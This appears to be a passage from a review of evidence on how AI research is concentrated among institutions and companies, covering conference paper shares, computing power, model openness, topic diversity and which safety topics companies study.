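
A company can contribute to many projects that other institutions lead, judging by first authorship. In research on bias in language models, Shrestha and colleagues found that Google had the largest share of contributions (15.2%) when they counted all authors, followed by Tsinghua. When they counted only first authors, Stanford and Renmin University of China were among the leaders.

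### Did concentration keep rising?

There seems to be no published series of the Herfindahl index or Gini coefficient for institutions at the leading AI conferences. Hung provides a Herfindahl series for 12 large producers, all of them countries except the EU. That index has risen since 2013, mainly because of China's growth. It is weak evidence of institutional concentration, since a country can gain a larger share through hundreds of small universities.

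The closest available evidence is a student project, *ML Publication Trends* (Lodha, 2025), which used a language model to standardise author affiliations at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2006 to 2024. The 20 largest institutions accounted for between roughly 35% and just over 50% of author entries each year. Their share was highest around 2016–2020 and may have fallen since.

Lodha chose the 20 institutions by their totals for the whole period and used the same list for every year. Most of the entries come from recent years, when the conferences were largest, so the list leaves out some institutions that were important early on. This makes early concentration look too low and exaggerates the rise. The data before 2017 come only from NeurIPS, so adding the other two conferences could also have changed the trend.

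The later levelling off is harder to explain this way, because the list should fit recent years well. Ahmed and Wahed's data stop in 2019, close to Lodha's peak. They may be right about the 2010s, but there is no good evidence that the same institutions have kept increasing their share.

### The new leaders

The top 20 institutions' share of papers can stay steady even if all 20 institutions change. If the three largest universities have 5%, 4% and 3% of papers, and three others later replace them with the same shares, every measure of concentration stays the same.

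Lodha found that 11 of the top 20 institutions in 2010–2015 were still in the top 20 in 2019–2023. Google was first in both periods, and Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft also stayed near the top. The nine newcomers included Tsinghua, Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Oxford, IBM and Amazon, while Toronto, Columbia and Cambridge were among those that dropped out.

The change was faster after that. The next table groups the eight largest institutions in each period by country. The first two rows use Lodha's lists, and the others use Paper Copilot's.

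| Conferences | American | Chinese, including Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2010–2015 | 8 | 0 |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2019–2023 | 6 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1 | 7 |
| ICLR 2026 | 0 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because Lodha and Paper Copilot process affiliations differently, and the ICLR data may be missing American authors. But missing data doesn't fully explain the last row, because SuanNi's figures, which count papers, also show that the top five institutions at ICLR 2026 were all Chinese. The leading American universities had about half as many papers as Tsinghua.

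In research on language models, *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) describes academic institutions as increasingly prominent alongside companies.

New institutions can also rise quickly. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) name the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, then six years old, among the institutions that stood out at NeurIPS 2025.

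The rise of these newcomers is some evidence against the idea that expensive computing kept the leaders of 2012 in the lead. But the newcomers may have had plenty of money and equipment, so their rise doesn't show that a poorly funded university could also become a leader.

Tsinghua doesn't appear to have traded quality for volume, although American institutions together led in talks at ICLR. By SuanNi's figures, ICLR chose 19 of Tsinghua's papers for full talks, more than from any American institution. That was 5.7% of Tsinghua's papers, compared with about 4% for the conference as a whole. Stanford had a similar rate, with 10 talks from roughly half as many papers.

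### Names, size and growth

Any ranking of institutions depends on which names the researcher counts as one institution. Ahmed and Wahed put DeepMind, Google Brain and the self-driving car company Waymo under Google. Yamauchi and Katsurai kept Microsoft's laboratories separate and found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had each published more than 500 papers with universities. Adding the other Microsoft laboratories would probably put Microsoft well ahead of Alibaba.

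Merging two institutions with shares a and b always raises the Herfindahl index, by:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Merging two laboratories with shares of 3% each would add 0.0018 to the index. The index for ICLR 2026 was at most 0.026, so a few such mergers would raise it noticeably.

Public research bodies create the same problem. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has many institutes but usually appears as one producer. Lodha counts each University of California campus separately, and lists the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, rather than all the Max Planck institutes combined, as Germany's largest producer. A ranking that treated these organisations alike could look quite different.

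Name matching can also credit papers to the wrong institution. Ahmed and Wahed found 260 papers from historically Black colleges and universities at the ten AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, and credited 157 of them to South Carolina State University. That is surprisingly many for one small institution, and the count may include papers from the much larger University of South Carolina. Even with these papers, historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions together had 3,173, fewer than Microsoft's 3,302.

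Missing affiliations add to the uncertainty. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a database with institutions for 74% of NeurIPS and ICLR papers but only 35% of ACL papers. Its institutional rankings are supposed to use only conferences with more than 50% coverage. The paper lists only the robotics conference ICRA as excluded under this rule, but ACL's 35% coverage should exclude it too.

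If the missing papers resemble the others, the leaders' shares will be about right, but some small institutions will be left out of the count. If software fails to recognise small institutions more often than large ones, the leaders' shares will be too high.

A university with 200 AI researchers will normally publish more than one with 20, even if each researcher is equally productive. In Ahmed and Wahed's data for all 57 conferences, the top 50 universities together had 67 papers per conference per year, or about 1.3 each. The 200 universities ranked 301–500 had 22 in total, or 0.11 each. Without staff numbers, we can't tell how much of this twelvefold gap comes from the top universities having more researchers.

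An institution can publish more papers and still lose share if the field grows faster. If a conference grows from 1,000 papers to 5,000 and its largest contributor goes from 60 to 200, that contributor's output more than triples while its share falls from 6% to 4%. A larger conference can also include more institutions that publish only one or two papers. These additional institutions lower the top-k share but can raise the Gini coefficient.

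### Citations, models and other sciences

Stanford and Google led among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, each with authors on 7 of them, according to Stanford HAI's count. Their 7% shares are close to the 6% held by Tsinghua, the leading institution at ICLR 2026, so the top institutions are about as prominent among highly cited papers as at a selective conference. With only 100 papers, though, one or two could change the order.

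Notable AI models are much more concentrated in a few institutions than papers are. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's list for 2025, or 44%, according to Stanford HAI. At ICLR 2026, the three largest institutions together had at most 8% of the credits.

AI papers may be no more concentrated in a few institutions than papers in other sciences. *Impact and Relevance of Cognition Journal in the Field of Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that 20 of 1,127 institutions produced 43% of 2,870 papers in the journal *Cognition* from 1999 to 2018. That share is within the range that Lodha found for machine learning. The 43% may be too high, because a paper by two of the top 20 institutions seems to count twice. *Cognition* is also only one journal and can't represent a whole science.

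AI's growing concentration may set it apart from other fields. Ahmed and Wahed cite earlier studies in which lower-ranked universities were catching up with elite ones in economics and the life sciences. One found that an early computer network, Bitnet, helped middle-ranked universities most because it made collaboration easier. Those studies date from 2008 to 2010, so they can't show whether other sciences also became more concentrated when AI did.

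## How much research capacity do companies hold beyond their share of papers?

According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 11.5% of AI publications and 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, and 91.6% of notable AI models in 2025. The figures differ because they count different things, and the extra year explains very little of the gap.

| Measure | Companies' share | Joint work with universities |
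|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | Counts once for each sector |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | 6% | Separate category |
| Notable models, 2025 | 91.6% | Separate category |

### What the three figures count

A publication count treats a routine conference paper the same as the report on a major model. Even if each of the 95 notable models of 2025 had its own paper, those papers would be less than 0.04% of a year's publications. Companies could therefore build every notable model with almost no effect on their share of publications.

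The 11.5% is also approximate. Stanford HAI attributes about 24.5% of publications in the United States to industry, 18% in China and 17% in Europe. The average weighted by output is 19%, and the three regions produce about 60% of the publications with a known country. For the world figure to be 11.5%, industry's share everywhere else, including Japan, South Korea and Canada, would have to be about 1%. That isn't plausible, so the regional and world charts probably use different counting rules.

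Both paper figures come from OpenAlex, which leaves out work that companies publish only on their own websites. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, though Anthropic had seven notable models in 2025.

The order of the sectors also depends on the database. Draux used Dimensions in *Research on artificial intelligence* and found that companies overtook governments in AI papers in 2021. Stanford HAI still has governments slightly ahead in 2024, with 12.4%. Dimensions counts specialised research institutes separately, and these probably include many state-run laboratories.

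Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it advances the state of the art, has historical importance or attracts many citations. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the citation threshold as the top 10% of AI publications from the same period.

These criteria leave out most of what universities do, such as developing theory, building datasets or explaining why a model fails. The first criterion also favours whoever has the most computing power, since larger models tend to get better results. The 91.6% figure therefore measures who builds leading models, a small but influential part of AI research.

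Epoch AI keeps adding models to the list, so the figures change. Stanford HAI's full chapter gives 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while its web summary of the chapter, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The two probably use different snapshots of the list, and the total of 95 may also have changed.

OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) have the highest counts among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart. The 20 counts give a Herfindahl index of about 0.09, the same concentration as 11 equal-sized producers. The equivalent number for papers at ICLR 2026 is at least 38.

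### The shift to industry before ChatGPT

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarised, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies were taking the lead in basic AI research, which universities had traditionally led. They compared companies' research inputs with their outputs.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
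| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Share of the ten largest models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that a company led on 20 benchmarks, alone or with a university | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

Companies' share of conference papers nearly doubled in 20 years, while their share of the largest models rose almost ninefold in 11 years, so most of the change isn't visible in the paper share alone.

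Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also compare the more than $340 billion that companies worldwide spent on AI in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because the first figure is global and probably includes a great deal of spending on products, while the second covers only part of one government.

*The Elephant in the Room* examined 78,187 papers, only in language research. The share with an author at one of 100 large technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, it reached about a quarter.

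The 14% figure is almost certainly too low. The list of companies came from the New York Stock Exchange, so it left out private ones such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. The researchers also extracted only 23,606 affiliations from all those papers, which suggests that many papers had none. Bosten and Kleinberg, who counted companies of every kind, found 36% for the same year.

Language conferences have also become a less complete record of the field. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established language researchers. Of the papers they published at the venues in the study, 76% to 80% appeared at language venues until 2020, but this share had fallen to 63% by 2025. General machine learning conferences took most of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, for example, so a study limited to language conferences would miss it.

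### Computing power

Besiroglu and colleagues selected, from 650 notable models, the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. The share of these built by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built 81% of those from 2022. They also built 16 of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while universities working alone built one.

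In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with company authors reported equipment about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of these company teams had more powerful equipment than the best-equipped academic teams, though some used equipment no more powerful than a typical university team's.

Most university researchers can use only a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips commonly used to train AI models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more online. The figures probably come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed academics about which GPUs they could use and for how long.

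Shared university systems are larger but often have long waits. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, puts them at a few hundred GPUs. Company clusters range from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs.

The most recent evidence comes from Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They used a language model to find the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences, then calculated:

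capacity = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

Based on the largest set-up each paper described, median capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the peak speed of four Nvidia A100 chips. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Most papers, even at leading conferences, therefore describe work done with a tiny fraction of the chips that Google used to train Gemini 2.5.

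Papers with company authors tended to report more computing capacity, even after Chen and colleagues allowed for year, conference and topic. But only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the measure ignores how long teams used them, so eight GPUs used for a day count the same as eight used for a year.

Part of this gap may reflect choice. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that many academics work on problems that don't need large models. They also found that university-only teams lost the most ground in areas where papers increasingly mentioned computing. This could be because universities were priced out, or because companies moved into commercially promising areas that happened to need large models.

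### Data and people

Companies with many users have records that a university could not produce even if it had more GPUs. Strauss and colleagues list usage logs, safety incident reports, and the data used to adjust a model's behaviour. Outside researchers can send questions to a commercial model, but they can't see how it behaves with millions of other users.

Public datasets are less clearly a company advantage. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that about a dozen institutions had created the datasets that accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they recorded in machine learning papers. These institutions included both universities and companies, so the finding is evidence of concentration in a few institutions more than in one sector.

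Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006, but from a small base. Their data stop before the generative AI boom, and the sources here contain no comparable figures for later years.

Many university researchers have ties to companies. For *The Elephant in the Room*, annotators looked up one randomly chosen author from each paper at ACL 2022. Among those with enough information online, 66% of faculty had received company funding, and 74% of students had held a company scholarship or internship. The student figure is less reliable, because two annotators who checked the same people agreed only 71% of the time on whether someone had been an intern.

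These ties give some academics access to company clusters during a joint project or internship, but the workshop report notes that they can't always publish the results.

### Do companies publish less than they used to?

No study seems to answer this question directly. Paper counts show no general retreat from publishing by companies. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, preprints written only by company authors rose from 1,902 in 2024 to 2,594 in 2025, or from about 8% to 9% of the papers with a known sector.

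Companies could publish more papers and still become less open. If they doubled their research staff and published 36% more papers, the average researcher would be publishing about a third less. Companies could also keep their most valuable results private while publishing more of everything else. A better test would be to follow the same researchers for several years and compare those at companies with those at universities.

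The evidence that companies disclose less about their models is much clearer. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without training code, the software used to produce a model. Only four had fully open training code. In 2020, about as many models had open code as had unreleased code.

Downloadable models don't solve this problem. Developers offered 45 of the models through an online interface and let anyone download many of the others, but they released training code for at most 15 of the 95. For several of the most expensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the number of parameters, the amount of training data and how long training took.

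The number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. This could be another sign of secrecy, but companies may also have written more of their best papers with universities, and the count of 6 doesn't include those joint papers.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI companies, have never published many papers. Using fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with the equivalent of 64 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, and Anthropic with 62, or about one a month each. These totals include research posts on the companies' websites, so a count of formal papers would be lower.

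### Has AI research become narrower?

If companies hold most of the computing power and data, they may also influence what everyone else studies. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on AI papers posted to arXiv up to August 2020. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to describe each paper as a mixture of more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in three ways:

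- Balance is how evenly papers are spread across topics, measured with the Herfindahl index or a similar formula.
- Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

A small example shows how these can disagree. Suppose a field's three topics are two kinds of deep learning and symbolic reasoning, an older approach based on explicit rules. The distance between the two kinds of deep learning is 0.2, and each is 0.8 from symbolic reasoning.

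| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning for images | 50% | 60% |
| Deep learning for language | 30% | 35% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 20% | 5% |
| Herfindahl index (higher means less balanced) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Weitzman diversity | no change | no change |

Symbolic reasoning has nearly disappeared, and Rao-Stirling diversity has halved. Weitzman diversity stays the same because somebody still works on all three topics.

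In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results with another topic model, a different definition of AI and equal numbers of papers from each year. Some versions of the analysis showed a decline at the end of the period, but the main result is that diversity stopped growing, which is a weaker claim than the "narrowing" in the title.

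Repeated random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure than samples of 1,000 papers without them. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and computer hardware. Universities did relatively more work on medicine, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning.

Their comparison of 188 individual organisations is less convincing. They estimated the difference between companies and other institutions in 18 ways and marked every result as statistically significant. By their own t-values, only 5 of the 18 meet the usual 5% threshold, and 3 point in the opposite direction. Half of the estimates also include a separate adjustment for each organisation. Because no organisation in the data changes type, those estimates can't isolate the effect of being a company.

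After adjustment for output and type of organisation, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research profiles, as did Google and Microsoft. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a narrow profile may come from working on the most popular problems, regardless of employer.

Companies that study only a few topics don't necessarily make the whole field narrower. If universities spread their work evenly over four topics and all companies work on a fifth, the field covers five topics instead of four, even though the companies cover only one. Companies reduce overall diversity only if they add to topics that are already large or draw other researchers into the companies' own topics.

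Klinger and colleagues think that companies draw other researchers towards their topics. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, a gap that remained after their adjustments. But a researcher may cite a company's model only because it is the standard comparison. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people who cite or work with companies then change their topics. They also accept that some variety may be unhelpful, for example if academics keep using an outdated method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

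The data end before most of the work on large language models. Diversity could have fallen sharply since then as researchers moved to one kind of model, or risen as they applied it to new subjects.

### Which safety topics do companies study?

Strauss and colleagues asked a similar question about research on the safety and reliability of generative AI. They compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities and used an OpenAI model to sort the safety papers into eight categories.

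Overall, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did. Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers from companies and 795 from universities. Their totals for generative AI add up only if they exclude these safety papers, in which case safety made up 15% of company papers and 12% of university papers. If the totals include them, the shares are 18% and 13%.

Companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers intend. By the end of the period, universities were producing almost all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives push companies towards problems they can study before release and away from harms their products might cause later.

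Their evidence for the second part is weaker. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, but only 6% of university papers did. Both figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which miss papers that use different terms. The study also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and often report safety tests, so it may have missed some company research.

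Company papers were cited far more often, on average, than university papers. Using fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues found 1,527 company papers on generative AI, with an average of 78 citations, and 3,578 university papers, with an average of 22. Google DeepMind received 58% of the companies' citations. Because the sample includes so few companies, these averages are weak evidence about industry as a whole.

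### Does the concentration do harm?

The strongest concern is that companies' AI systems are hard for outsiders to scrutinize. Researchers can't reproduce a model without its training code and data, and they can't study its effects on users without records of how people use it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite a 2018 example of outside scrutiny, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems. Their study required access to the products, which suggests that secrecy can be a bigger obstacle to this kind of work than a shortage of GPUs.

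Scrutinizing a company from the inside is also difficult. Klinger and colleagues write that Google opposed a paper on the risks of large language models, and that the dispute ended with the company dismissing two of its leading ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. One case can't show how often companies suppress research, and any count would miss cases that never become public.

A second concern is that the concentration will last. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentration could reduce competition in research as well as in products. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that lasting concentration follows from the technology itself. If developers improve models mainly by using more chips and data, whoever already has the most can keep improving fastest. The argument is theoretical, and new companies have still entered.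 DeepSeek and xAI, both founded in 2023, were among the producers of notable models in 2025, although both had ample funding.

Open models are one argument for worrying less about companies' research capacity. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied models of this kind rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Few of those researchers could have trained such a model from scratch. Uploads of models to the sharing site Hugging Face more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, and Google and Meta now account for a fairly small share of downloads there.

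Smaller models have also improved. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this largely by selecting better training data. That is encouraging for groups with less equipment, but similar results on several benchmarks don't mean the two models are equally capable. Universities still depend on companies for many of the open models they study, and a company can stop releasing them.

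Chen and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that researchers can do influential work without much computing power. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

They describe this as resources being more concentrated than impact, but the comparison doesn't show that, because it gives the citations of the best-equipped papers rather than the most-cited ones. Citations could be just as concentrated as GPUs, only in different papers. The figures do show that having more GPUs is a poor predictor of citations among papers accepted by leading conferences.

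The data leave out projects that universities abandoned for lack of GPUs, because those projects never became papers. They also leave out most of the largest company models, which rarely appear at these conferences. Researchers could therefore face a serious shortage of computing power even though it is only weakly linked to citations, if they respond to the shortage by choosing questions they can study with what they have.

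Public computing could reduce the shortage and help to measure its effects. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Besiroglu and colleagues want such programmes to prioritise work that companies are likely to neglect, such as independent study of large models. If a programme had to turn away some good applicants, researchers could compare the later papers of teams that narrowly won access with those of teams that narrowly missed out. A difference in their topics would be much better evidence of how computing power affects what teams study than a comparison between companies and universities.
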